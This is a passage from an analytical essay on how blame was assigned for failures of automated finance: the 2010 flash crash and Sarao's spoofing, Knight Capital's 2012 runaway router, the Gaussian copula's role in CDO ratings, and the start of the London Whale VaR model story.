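But the staff also found a short burst of much faster reselling. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, and finished with only about 200 more than they had started with. (The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces these figures from the staff's summary.) They traded about 135 contracts for every one they kept. This makes a value of m above 11 plausible for a few seconds, though the ratio is not itself m because the traders were also handling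 other people's orders. The algorithm worked from a full minute's volume, so such a brief burst would have affected it less than the ratio suggests.

### One seller in the headlines

Many journalists simplified the staff's findings. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* gave the answer as "One big, bad trade", although the article also described the feedback. The futures magazine FOW used the headline *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* called the selling algorithm "the face of evil behind the crash".

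CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) read the same findings differently. He wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit" and listed bad news from Europe, scarce buyers and the links between markets alongside the big sale. A writer at the investment magazine aiCIO thought the staff had treated Waddell & Reed less harshly than the news stories had, and that the full account was too complex for headlines. But the staff were partly responsible for the coverage, because they began their narrative with one enormous sale, and readers tend to take the first event in a story for its cause.

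The headlines also left out who had designed the algorithm. Flood reported in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* that it belonged to Waddell & Reed's broker, Barclays Capital, which the staff never mentioned. According to the New York Times account copied in *Flash Crash report released*, Barclays supplied a widely used algorithm and Waddell & Reed set its parameters. If so, both firms were designers, since Barclays chose the code and Waddell & Reed chose the settings, including the 9% and the lack of a minimum price.

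It is still unclear whether the algorithm had a minimum price. Eric Hunsader, the founder of the market data firm Nanex, had the raw data from the trade and told Flood that the algorithm clearly took price into account. A CFTC spokesman replied that investigators had interviewed both the fund manager and the broker and were confident of their description. The agency declined to comment on whether they had spoken to the Barclays engineers. The Trade's *Mixed signals on 6 May* quotes a broker's research director who thought a price limit would have been an important protection.

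If the staff were right about the settings, the crash was partly a specification failure, because a careful reader of the instructions could have asked what would happen if volume rose because nobody wanted to hold the contracts. It was also an interaction failure, because that reader could not have learned the value of m from the instructions. People close to the trade told Flood that the algorithm had previously executed far larger orders without trouble.

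### The case against the big sale

The exchange objected most directly. CME Group (2010) replied to the staff on October 1 that the fund's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The fund sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

The first figure is weak evidence, since the crash itself inflated the day's volume. The 5% figure can also mislead, because a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume has a smaller share of the current minute whenever trading is speeding up. If volume grows 1.8-fold in a minute, the share drops to 5% even if the program follows its instructions exactly. But the third figure is a real difficulty for blaming the sale alone. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts as prices fell and about 40,000 as they recovered,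 so the same kind of selling accompanied both the collapse and the recovery, and the difference was whether others were willing to buy.

CME Group, which was defending its own market, blamed European news and badly coordinated stock exchanges. Nanex blamed the fast traders. Hunsader told Euromoney that the fund was a "red herring" and that one unnamed trader had bought 3,000 of its contracts and resold them within 50 milliseconds. That sale used up all ten visible price levels of buy orders, and the shares and funds linked to the E-mini had to change price immediately, which flooded data systems with updates. He suspected that the trader "may have been trying to make an impact", although the speed of a trade is weak evidence of its purpose.

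Kirilenko and colleagues had better data than either. Their records identified each of the 15,422 accounts that traded the main E-mini contract on May 6, including 16 that they classified as high-frequency traders. Those 16 behaved mostly as they had on the previous three days. Their combined position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and during the fall their buying and selling followed nearly the same statistical pattern as before. The researchers concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, by taking the last contracts at each price ahead of slower traders and by selling their holdings at critical moments.

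This clears the high-frequency traders of starting the crash, but it does not show that their usual conduct was safe. A limit of about 4,000 contracts is sensible for a firm that wants to avoid risk. It also meant that traders responsible for over a quarter of the day's volume could hold only about a twentieth of what the fund was selling. Others were also selling heavily. Around the low point, accounts that were heavy net sellers for the day sold 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, while the fund averaged about 2,600 during the fall.

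The study does not independently confirm the official account. Its four authors had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the staff based part of the official account on the study's first draft. The CFTC later cut off academic access to the data, and Kirilenko and colleagues warn that other researchers will probably never be able to check their results.

In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) studied arbitrageurs, who trade on gaps between related prices, as LTCM did. When E-minis fall below the value of the shares they represent, arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares, which brings in buyers from every stock exchange. If arbitrageurs stop, someone selling E-minis in Chicago can sell only to buyers there. According to the summary in INSEAD Knowledge, related prices in different markets had already diverged just before the crash,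 and the shares in which arbitrage failed first were the first to crash.

On this account, the fund was partly a victim because it sold at terrible prices. Menkveld's earlier version used trading records supplied by the seller. Themis Trading, a brokerage critical of high-frequency trading, quotes that version as saying that the seller's trades "did not cause any of the steep price declines" before the pause "in a direct manner". This does not rule out the staff's account, in which most of the harm was indirect. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". Arbitrage may have failed because prices were moving too fast to trade on safely. In that case, the failure of arbitrage worsened a crash that something else had started.

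### Navinder Sarao

On April 21, 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao at the request of American prosecutors. The CFTC said that Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport, had contributed to the flash crash. He does not appear in the official findings of 2010.

Sarao was a spoofer, a trader who misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders he intends to cancel. According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), his main method was to use a program that placed about five large sell orders a few steps above the current price. The program moved the orders whenever the price moved, usually within half a second, so that they were unlikely to be filled. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices, and Sarao bought. On May 6 he switched the program on about 14 times, producing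 about 85 orders. While it was running, those orders made up over 20% of the sell orders waiting to be filled.

A grand jury indicted Sarao on 22 counts: one of wire fraud, ten of commodities fraud, ten of price manipulation and one of spoofing. On November 9, 2016, he pleaded guilty to the wire fraud, which ran from 2009 to 2014, and to the spoofing count, which concerned five orders placed on March 10, 2014. He agreed that he had made at least $12.87 million illegally. In a civil settlement announced the same day, he admitted the allegations in the CFTC's complaint and accepted a permanent trading ban and more than $38 million in penalties, according to the CFTC (2016). Morris (2016) reported in Fortune that he could expect 78 to 97 months in prison, but in January 2020 the judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

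Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016), a Reuters report, said Navinder Sarao had admitted to charges that he contributed to the crash. But the statement of facts in his plea agreement describes his trading on May 6 without mentioning the crash, so we can learn very little from his criminal conviction about how much of the fall he caused.

Researchers who examined the entire order book, millisecond by millisecond, thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. The plea agreement supports their view, since he ran the same program on May 4 and 5, and some 3,650 times in all, without setting off anything comparable. Fake orders equal to a fifth of the sell side could still have made a fragile market more fragile. It is therefore defensible to say that Sarao contributed to the crash, but not that he caused it.

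Similar reasoning applies to the other suspects. High-frequency traders had behaved much the same way on the three previous days, and Barclays' algorithm had handled bigger orders. The size of the fund's sale was the most unusual thing on May 6. It produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year, so the staff had a fair reason to begin with it. But the sale did so much damage only because of thin markets, hot-potato trading and perhaps Sarao's fake orders, and no study has established how much each contributed.

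The CFTC's accounts from 2010 and 2015 are the closest this case offers to one author writing at two dates. In 2010 its staff described a legal sale and interacting trading programs, and in 2015 its enforcement lawyers accused a trader of manipulation. Blame had moved toward a person, but not toward the designers of the fund's algorithm or the high-frequency programs. The change partly reflects the lawyers' job, which is to charge people who break rules. No one identified a rule that the fund broke by hedging its portfolio with a badly chosen setting.

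In response to Sarao's arrest, CME Group (2015) said that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with an official account that starts with a sale of futures.

### Why the readings differ

Borch argues that people disagreed about the cause partly because they disagreed about what the event was. MacKenzie, who also studied LTCM, included both the fall in Chicago and the chaos in New York's share markets, and called the event the "first generalized crisis" of automated high-frequency trading. The physicist Didier Sornette and his co-author Susanne von der Becke counted only the fall. Leaving out the recovery makes automated markets look more dangerous, because programs probably also helped prices recover.

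Observers also disagreed about whether such crashes were rare. Anton Golub and two colleagues found 5,140 "mini flash crashes" in four months of trading, or dozens a day. They counted each time a share ticked down at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8% within a second and a half. But a 0.8% drop in one share is much smaller than a 9% drop in the Dow, so it is doubtful that the two have the same causes.

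In Borch's view, the crash still attracts interest because it matched two old fears, of technology escaping human control and of people losing their judgment in a crowd. Writers about May 6 combined these fears by describing programs as a panicking herd. That description is partly wrong, because people in the classic accounts of crowds cannot step aside, whereas many programs withdrew from the market when prices became too volatile, as their designers had intended. But when the programs withdrew, they left fewer buyers for everyone else.

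He also doubts that the crash did as much harm as its fame suggests. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, estimated that it triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' "stop-loss" orders, which sell a share automatically once it falls below a set price. If those orders went through at 10% below the day's closing prices, the investors lost over $200 million. By comparison, the market fell 23% in a day in October 1987 and stayed down for months. None of the roughly thirty people in electronic trading whom Borch interviewed described the event as dramatically as popular accounts do, and one high-frequency trader preferred to call it a "Flash Recovery". But most of them made their living from such markets and had reason to be relaxed about them.

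Self-interest and limited evidence explain more about specialists' choice of culprits than old fears do, though those fears can explain why the public suspected machines within an hour. CME Group defended futures trading. Congressman Paul Kanjorski cited the staff's findings in support of tighter control of high-frequency trading, CNNMoney reported, while the FIA (2010), a futures industry association, published a statement welcoming the same findings from its group of firms that trade with their own money. Few outsiders could see who had traded with whom, so rival explanations were hard to disprove.

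Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that complex and tightly linked systems will sometimes fail even when no one makes an error. The theory would predict a crash like this one, but an investigator could not use it to work out which link to fix.

### The remedies

Regulators started changing the rules well before they had an agreed explanation.

| Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Buyers disappear for a few minutes | In June 2010 the SEC approved "circuit breakers": a five-minute halt on every American exchange for a share that moves 10% within five minutes |
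| Shares sell at absurd prices when real buyers leave | An end to "stub quotes", token offers to buy for as little as a penny, and common rules for canceling mistaken trades |
| Regulators cannot quickly see who traded | From 2011, anyone trading 2 million shares or $20 million in a day must register with the SEC |
| A trader deceives the market | Sarao's prosecution, financial penalties and trading ban |
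| High-frequency trading is harmful in itself | Proposals around the world for a tax on trades or limits on the number of messages a trader can send |

Regulators introduced the circuit breakers three months before the staff published its findings. The SEC proposed the registration rule for large traders in April 2010, before the crash, and adopted it in *Large Trader Reporting* (2011). Neither remedy depends on knowing who started the crash. A halt gives buyers time to return whether the seller is a mutual fund, a spoofer or someone who mistyped an order. The five-second pause in Chicago is encouraging evidence, though it is a single case and prices might have recovered anyway.

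Halts can do harm if only some exchanges use them. The New York Stock Exchange briefly slowed or stopped trading in some shares on May 6 while other exchanges carried on. The Economist reported that orders diverted to those exchanges added to the pressure there. CME Group wanted the same procedures everywhere. Kirilenko and colleagues also favored short pauses, followed by an auction to restart trading. They opposed special taxes and fees because high-frequency traders would pass the cost on to slower investors.

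None of these measures required brokers or funds to stop selling in proportion to volume, the one design choice that the staff had described in detail. The staff made no recommendations, which surprised some on Wall Street. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* listed another proposal then before the SEC, to stop brokers from giving fast-trading customers unchecked access to the exchanges. That proposal became the market access rule, which Knight Capital later broke.

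## Who was blamed when Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes?

Knight Capital, which did about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, was the first firm the SEC charged with breaking the market access rule. Its accident of August 1, 2012 is much easier to reconstruct than the flash crash, because one company owned the program and the servers and bore the loss. The most detailed public account is the SEC's order of October 16, 2013. Academic researchers also rely on it, including Min and Borch (2022) in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*.

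### From unused code to four million trades

Knight's router split "parent" orders into "child" orders. A parent order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten child orders for 100 each. The counter in Power Peg, the old function behind the accident, added up the shares traded so far and stopped the function when the parent order was filled.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the code because they wanted it for another application. Power Peg would no longer have stopped once started, but nobody noticed because it wasn't in use.

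In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in the New York Stock Exchange's retail program. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and used the same flag, so an order with the flag set to "yes" would run the new function on an updated server and Power Peg on one that hadn't been updated. This was safe only if every server had the update. Staff began installing it on July 27, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight.

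The first signs of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on August 1, from orders for trading before the market opened. These orders led another Knight system to send the 97 e-mails, which mentioned the router and an error called "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and according to the SEC its staff "generally did not review them" on arrival. Reading one might not have helped much, because the recipient would have had to know about a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier and guess that "disabled" meant it might be about to run.

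When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that these orders were complete, but the router never received that information. Power Peg turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight was doing over half of the trading.

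Knight's technology staff tried to fix the problem while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", and these orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

### A glitch, a bug or a bad firm

Most early reports blamed the software. *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012), an Associated Press story from the day after, called it "one costly glitch". The New York Times followed with *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012). Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, blamed "a large bug" (*Why Knight won't be the only one*, Cendrowski, 2012), and later said that the bug had triggered "dormant" code, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Joyce's explanation was accurate, but it conveniently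 left out who had written the code and who had left it there.

Others blamed people from the start. Steve Woodyatt, who ran a trading software company, said in WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?* that machines only do what their human developers tell them to. He was right to suspect human error, but he wrongly thought someone had specified a bad trading strategy. After the Wall Street Journal reported the incomplete update in mid-August, INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group* concluded that the story "starts and ends with human error". The article added that responsibility would be hard to assign, because the trades were accidental and the computers had been too fast for the people trying to stop them.

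Within days, SEC chair Mary Schapiro called the error "unacceptable", CBS News reported in *SEC head calls software glitch "unacceptable"*. In the same statement, which the law firm CMS quoted in *SEC* (2012), she said that rules already required brokers who trade by computer to check their systems. She also said that the circuit breakers introduced after the flash crash had limited the damage.

The SEC blamed the broker both in Schapiro's statement and in its order fourteen months later, in 2013. Because both came from the same agency, comparing them is a good test of whether blame moves. SEC investigators learned far more about the code in between, but this only added to their complaints against Knight and didn't lead them to blame anyone else. Blame moved from the program to the firm mainly in the press and in Knight's own statements. As Knight's chief executive, Joyce had an obvious reason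 to blame the program first.

### What the rule required

The SEC wanted the market access rule to end customers' unchecked, or "naked", access to exchanges, but also applied it to brokers' own trading. A broker had to have controls that applied before an order reached the market, review them every year and have its chief executive certify that the controls complied with the rule.

The officials who wrote the rule had imagined an accident much like Knight's. In the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), they described a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the total is

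1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million.

They published this 21 months before Knight's accident, so the basic danger was not something that regulators discovered in hindsight.

The SEC found six kinds of breach. They vary a lot in how much they had to do with the loss.

| What Knight lacked | Kind of fault | Likely effect on August 1 if Knight had had it |
|---|---|---|
| A check on orders leaving the router | Design | It could have blocked the repeated child orders |
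| Firm-wide capital limits that automatically stopped new orders | Design | The router would have stopped much sooner |
| Procedures for installing and retesting code, and for handling incidents | Mostly supervision | A second technician could have found the missed server |
| Adequate reviews of its controls | Management | Reviewers might have noticed that the limits were missing |
| A complete written description of its controls | Records | Little direct effect |
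| A valid certificate from the chief executive | Records | None |

The first two breaches are faults in the firm's own design. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the router. The final positions came to $6.65 billion, so at a steady pace the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. At the same pace, even a hypothetical $500 million limit, if connected to a control that could stop the router, would have done so in under three and a half minutes.

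In March 2012 Joyce signed a certificate that had nothing to do with the loss. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, that he had not noticed it and that he believed he was certifying compliance, but it still counted the certificate as a breach.

Some of the other charges went further than the rule's wording. *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) of the Code of Federal Regulations mentions capital limits and duplicate orders, but not having a second technician check an installation or retesting old code. For those, the SEC relied on the general duty to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, noted that the agency had never issued formal guidance on the rule.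 The firm thought that several of the findings resembled a separate regulation, which the SEC had proposed only in March 2013 and which would not have covered brokers in general. Knight therefore had little warning that one unchecked installation might break federal law.

The SEC also found that Knight had acted "willfully". The SEC explained in a footnote that in securities law the word means only that someone knows what they are doing, whether or not they know that it breaks a rule. It also recorded that Joyce and the eight senior employees who reported to him on the rule all believed that Knight was complying. Saxena White's *Knight Capital Group, Inc*, a page by lawyers who sued the company for its investors, repeats that Knight "willfully violated the securities laws" but leaves out the definition, so readers could take the phrase as an accusation of deliberate wrongdoing.

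### Who paid

The SEC penalized only the company. It censured Knight, fined it $12 million (about 2.6% of its loss), and made it hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. The entry in NYU Law's database of SEC cases, *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, lists no individual defendant.

Joyce left in July 2013, two days after Knight completed its merger with a competitor, Getco. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013) reports that the new company's chief executive praised his devotion to clients, and it gives no sign that he was pushed out. The investors' lawsuit named certain senior executives as well as the company. The parties settled it for $13 million while a motion to dismiss was pending, so no court ruled on whether the executives had misled anyone.

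Shareholders bore most of the cost. Knight's shares lost about 75% of their value in two days. To stay in business, the company then raised $400 million by selling stock convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, at roughly $1.50 a share (Knight Capital Group, 2012). The SEC's fine was so small next to these losses that it could add little to any broker's reasons for avoiding such an accident.

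American regulators later placed some responsibility on individual designers. In *SEC Approves Rule to Require Registration of Associated Persons* (2016), FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, announced that anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm would have to pass an exam and register from January 30, 2017. The rule covers routers that split parent orders into child orders, but exempts staff who only put an algorithm into service. The lead developer of Knight's new code would probably have had to register under this rule, but the technician who missed the server would not. FINRA presented the rule as part of a wider effort on automated trading, not as a response to Knight, and kept firms responsible for whatever their algorithms do.

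### Allspaw's objection

The technician appears in one sentence of the SEC's order. On Kitchen Soap, Allspaw asks whether this person had support from colleagues or lost their job, which the SEC did not report. His larger complaint is that a list of omissions is not an explanation. He bases this on the idea that people do what makes sense to them at the time, given their goals, their attention and what they can see.

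The SEC's order lists many omissions. The SEC writes, for instance, that "a simple double-check" could have prevented the accident. This is probably true, but it doesn't explain why Knight's staff thought they could do without one.

Allspaw's best example is the removal of the good code. Knight had just installed new software, the trouble began on the first morning of its use, and going back to the last version that worked is a standard fix. The removal looks like a blunder in the order, but only someone who already knew about the flag and the missing counter could have seen that the old version was the dangerous one.

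He is less convincing when he adds that nobody can write down in advance how to diagnose a fault. The SEC complained that staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty router from the market, and they could have done that without diagnosing the fault. They would still have needed some time. Min and Borch studied Tyler Capital, a London trading firm that takes unusual care over reliability. When a ship's anchor cut both of its transatlantic data cables in 2017, the firm's staff took almost 30 minutes to shut down trading. Tyler's trading was otherwise working normally, so the shutdown was less urgent than at Knight. Even so, the case suggests that a broker should not depend on people to stop a program that can build up $150 million of positions a minute. That is a reason to criticize Knight more for lacking an automatic limit than for its staff's slow response.

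The order also explains more than Allspaw acknowledges. He asks why programmers moved the counter in 2005, which the SEC briefly explains in a part of the order that he left out of his annotated copy. He also asks what made Knight confident in its controls, but skips the SEC's description of the firm's first review under the rule. In that 2011 review, compliance staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. Such a review can easily leave a firm sincerely confident, because testing the listed controls won't reveal a missing one.

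Allspaw also dismisses the section on capital limits as having little value for explanation or prevention. But it describes what senior staff could see that morning, which is the kind of explanation he wants, and it makes their delay much easier to understand. They noticed a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account normally held leftovers from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

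### The $7.5 million warning

Allspaw and the SEC also disagree about an earlier accident. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test. On Monday, one of its trading desks was still using the test data to generate automatic price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm then restricted the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. The SEC faulted Knight for reacting "narrowly", with changes that would prevent only the same mistake.

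This is a criticism of how a firm learns, which Allspaw says one should not expect from an enforcement order. He replies that anyone who knows the outcome can pick out old warnings. That is a fair point about Power Peg, since the earlier error involved a different desk and system, and nobody could have predicted from it which code would fail next. But Knight had already seen one of its programs send bad prices to the market, and could have asked what would stop the next program that did so, without knowing which program it would be. The same desk had other erroneous trades in the months before August 2012.

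Hindsight probably had more influence on which firm the SEC pursued. By the SEC's own account, Knight had been breaking the rule for over a year. The SEC brought its first case under the rule only after a broker had nearly collapsed, though WilmerHale notes that some exchanges had enforced it earlier against other firms. Brokers with equally poor controls but better luck may have heard nothing from the SEC.

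### Why blaming the designers fits this case

Power Peg repeated an instruction after Knight had removed the part that would have stopped it. It was not an optimizer, because it had no objective and did not choose among actions. The router did choose where to send orders, but those choices did not cause the accident.

Knight by itself could also have found and corrected each step that led to the loss, without knowing about other firms' programs. Its programmers could have deleted Power Peg in 2003, retested it in 2005 or given the new code a new flag in 2012, and someone could have compared the eight servers. By contrast, the people who set the flash crash's selling algorithm to 9% of volume could not have learned from their own code how often other traders would resell each contract, and LTCM's partners could not see their rivals' positions. Blaming design and deployment therefore suits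 Knight better than the flash crash or LTCM, because it leads directly to repairs that would have worked.

Blaming any one designer is harder to justify. The programmers who moved the counter in 2005 were working around a function that Knight had already retired, and those who reused the flag in 2012 expected Power Peg to be gone. The mistakes became dangerous only in combination, nine years after the first, and only the firm was in a position to keep track of them all.

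Min and Borch recommend better safeguards inside trading firms partly to avoid collapses like Knight's. They also warn that the same safeguards can make a market-wide crash worse, as when programs withdrew from trading during the flash crash. Volatile prices helped trigger those withdrawals, and delays in the New York Stock Exchange's public price data also led many firms' programs to stop.

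## Who is blamed when a risk model turns out to be wrong?

Knight's router caused damage directly by sending orders. A risk model only estimates what a loan or portfolio might lose, and people then decide how much to buy. If the estimate is wrong, critics can blame whoever invented the model, chose its settings, relied on it or found it convenient. Three cases from the years around the 2008 financial crisis ended differently. A journalist gave the inventor of one formula a reputation for wrecking the world economy. JPMorgan Chase paid about $1 billion in penalties, but prosecutors dropped the criminal charges against its traders. The SEC banned the founder of an investment firm from the industry for life.

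### How one number produces many defaults

The Gaussian copula is a family of models for estimating how many borrowers in a pool will default together. Banks and rating agencies used it to evaluate collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The creator of a CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds and sells investors claims on its income, divided into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after defaults have wiped out all the tranches below it.

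Take two loans, each with a 2% chance of default. If the borrowers' fortunes are unrelated, the chance that both default is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. If they always fail together, it is 1 in 50. To place a pool somewhere between these extremes, the model gives every borrower a hidden score:

score = √ρ × (state of the economy) + √(1 − ρ) × (borrower's own luck).

Both parts of a borrower's score are random draws from a standard bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. A borrower defaults if its score falls in the lowest 2% of the curve. Defaults are nearly independent when ρ is close to 0, but when ρ is high, a poor draw for the economy can make much of the pool default at once.

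Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist in California, built the first such model in finance between 1987 and 1991, as MacKenzie and Spears (2013) recount in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*. He showed that in a very large pool of equal loans, the chance that no more than a share x of them default is

N[(√(1 − ρ) N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) / √ρ],

where p is each loan's chance of default, N gives the share of the bell curve below a score, and N⁻¹ does the reverse. A p of 2% is roughly right for a company with a low investment-grade rating over five years. It gives these results:

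| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that over 10% of loans default | Chance that over 20% of loans default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 5.4% | 2.5% |

In every row, an average of 2% of the loans default. But a tranche that loses money only when more than 20% of them default is about 190 times as likely to lose money at a correlation of 0.3 as at 0.1. Choosing too low a correlation makes a risky tranche look almost perfectly safe, and modelers had very little data to base that choice on.

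### David Li

In February 2009 Wired ran an article by Felix Salmon that its editors introduced as "The Formula That Killed Wall Street". It centered on David X. Li, who grew up in rural China, studied actuarial science and statistics in Canada and became a modeler at Canadian banks. Salmon wrote that Li's formula would "go down in history as instrumental in causing the unfathomable losses". He also quoted an analyst who blamed bankers for misreading the model rather than Li for inventing it, but the headline and the account of Li's life suggested that he was to blame.

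Donald MacKenzie, who had earlier studied LTCM, and his colleague Taylor Spears reconstructed the model's history from documents and 114 interviews, 29 of them with modelers. They found that Li's contribution was fairly narrow. Vasicek's model came first, and in 1997 J.P. Morgan released CreditMetrics, software with much the same mathematics. Both estimated whether companies would default within a single period, but Li wanted to model when they would default. Around 1999 he borrowed the copula function from actuaries, who were using it to study "broken heart" syndrome, the raised risk of dying after a spouse's death.

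The rating agencies, whose models did the most harm, hardly used Li's copula approach. Standard & Poor's didn't adopt a full copula model like Li's until December 2005, and Fitch kept its one-period model. The losses that crippled financial firms came from CDOs made of mortgage-backed securities. Citigroup lost $34 billion on these, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. Banks' derivatives desks, which did use Li's approach, lost around a billion dollars, which a global bank can survive.

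The agencies rated mortgage CDOs in two steps. One group rated the mortgage securities, using default records from a period when house prices had risen almost continuously. A separate group then analyzed the CDO, treating those securities much like company bonds. In 2001 Standard & Poor's set the correlation between two securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit) at 0.3, the same as for two companies in one industry. The true correlation was probably much higher, because each mortgage security already pools many loans. Individual borrowers' bad luck largely averages out within a pool, and the main remaining danger is one that all the borrowers share, such as a national fall in house prices.

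MacKenzie and Spears conclude in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (2013), a companion article, that Salmon was "quite wrong" to focus on Li. They are right about Li, but their evidence does not clear designers in general. Teams at the agencies chose the 0.3 and the years of data, and anyone could have questioned these design choices by asking what would happen if house prices fell everywhere. The agencies' ratings were therefore a specification failure, and those teams are better candidates for blame than Li, who adapted the mathematics.

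### Why banks kept a model that their modelers disliked

Some modelers were already criticizing the Gaussian copula before the crisis, which is evidence against the popular explanation that bankers trusted the mathematics blindly. Of eight modelers MacKenzie and Spears had interviewed by then, five gave an opinion of the copula. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it, and one of the four called it "fundamentally flawed". The fifth defended it but conceded that it underestimated extreme events. According to the model, a single correlation should describe the whole pool, but to match market prices traders always had to enter a higher correlation for the top tranche than for the middle ones.

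Banks kept using the standard copula largely because it let them book profits. Suppose a trader sells a client a ten-year deal for $100 million that is worth $95 million. If the bank records the $5 million as profit on the first day, it counts toward the trader's bonus that year. If the bank spreads the profit over ten years, the trader will probably have left before most of it appears. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, auditors and regulators looked harder at first-day profits. They wanted inputs observable in the market and evidence that the trader had hedged the deal. The standard copula met both requirements because everyone else used it.

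A trader with a better model would have struggled to use it. The bank's risk controllers would have checked the hedges against the standard model and found them wrong, and the trades could have lost money for years while the rest of the market kept using the standard model to set prices. One modeler said in January 2007 that the main use of a model was as "a device for being able to book P&L", meaning profit and loss. The standard model also let traders at different banks negotiate by agreeing on a correlation, which then determined the price. J.P. Morgan's modelers developed the version that became the market standard, but the bank adopted it for its own valuations only a year later, after everyone else had.

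Other people deliberately exploited the rating agencies' models. Standard & Poor's let anyone download its software, so a bank could test a CDO before asking for a rating. Two interviewees had used optimization programs to find the highest-yielding pool that would still produce large tranches with the top rating, AAA. Because investors usually demand the highest yields on the securities they consider riskiest, the programs tended to select risks that the agencies' models missed. As more firms did this, the ratings became less accurate.

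Eight interviews are a small sample, and a market upset in May 2005 may have turned some of the modelers against the copula before MacKenzie and Spears met them. Their findings also apply better to the people who built and traded with the model than to those who bought the resulting securities. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model it used, he got a blank stare, because the firm had none of its own. Many people did blindly trust a rating, but few of them would have known the formula behind it. If Li had never written his paper, the agencies would still have had CreditMetrics-style models, and bankers would have had the same reasons to exploit them.

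### The London Whale

At JPMorgan, traders had more influence over the model that was supposed to restrain them. The chief investment office invested the bank's surplus deposits. Bruno Iksil, one of its London traders, bet so heavily on credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts) that rivals nicknamed him the London Whale. A summary exhibit in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) shows the portfolio growing from $4 billion in January 2011 to $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion by March 30, 2012. The bank eventually lost more than $6 billion on it.

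JPMorgan limited such trading partly by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a few days in every hundred. In January 2012 Iksil's portfolio pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit. The office was already working on a new VaR model. Late that month, someone predicted in an e-mail that the new model would cut the office's VaR from more than $115 million to about $76 million and that "limit issues should therefore cease". In another e-mail, someone advised colleagues to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", the staff who had to approve the model. They approved it at the end of January.

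The analyst who wrote the model worked for the traders, had never built a VaR model before and felt "rushed" and "under a lot of pressure", according to the Senate staff's report as quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. Every day he loaded trading data by hand into the spreadsheets that ran the calculations.

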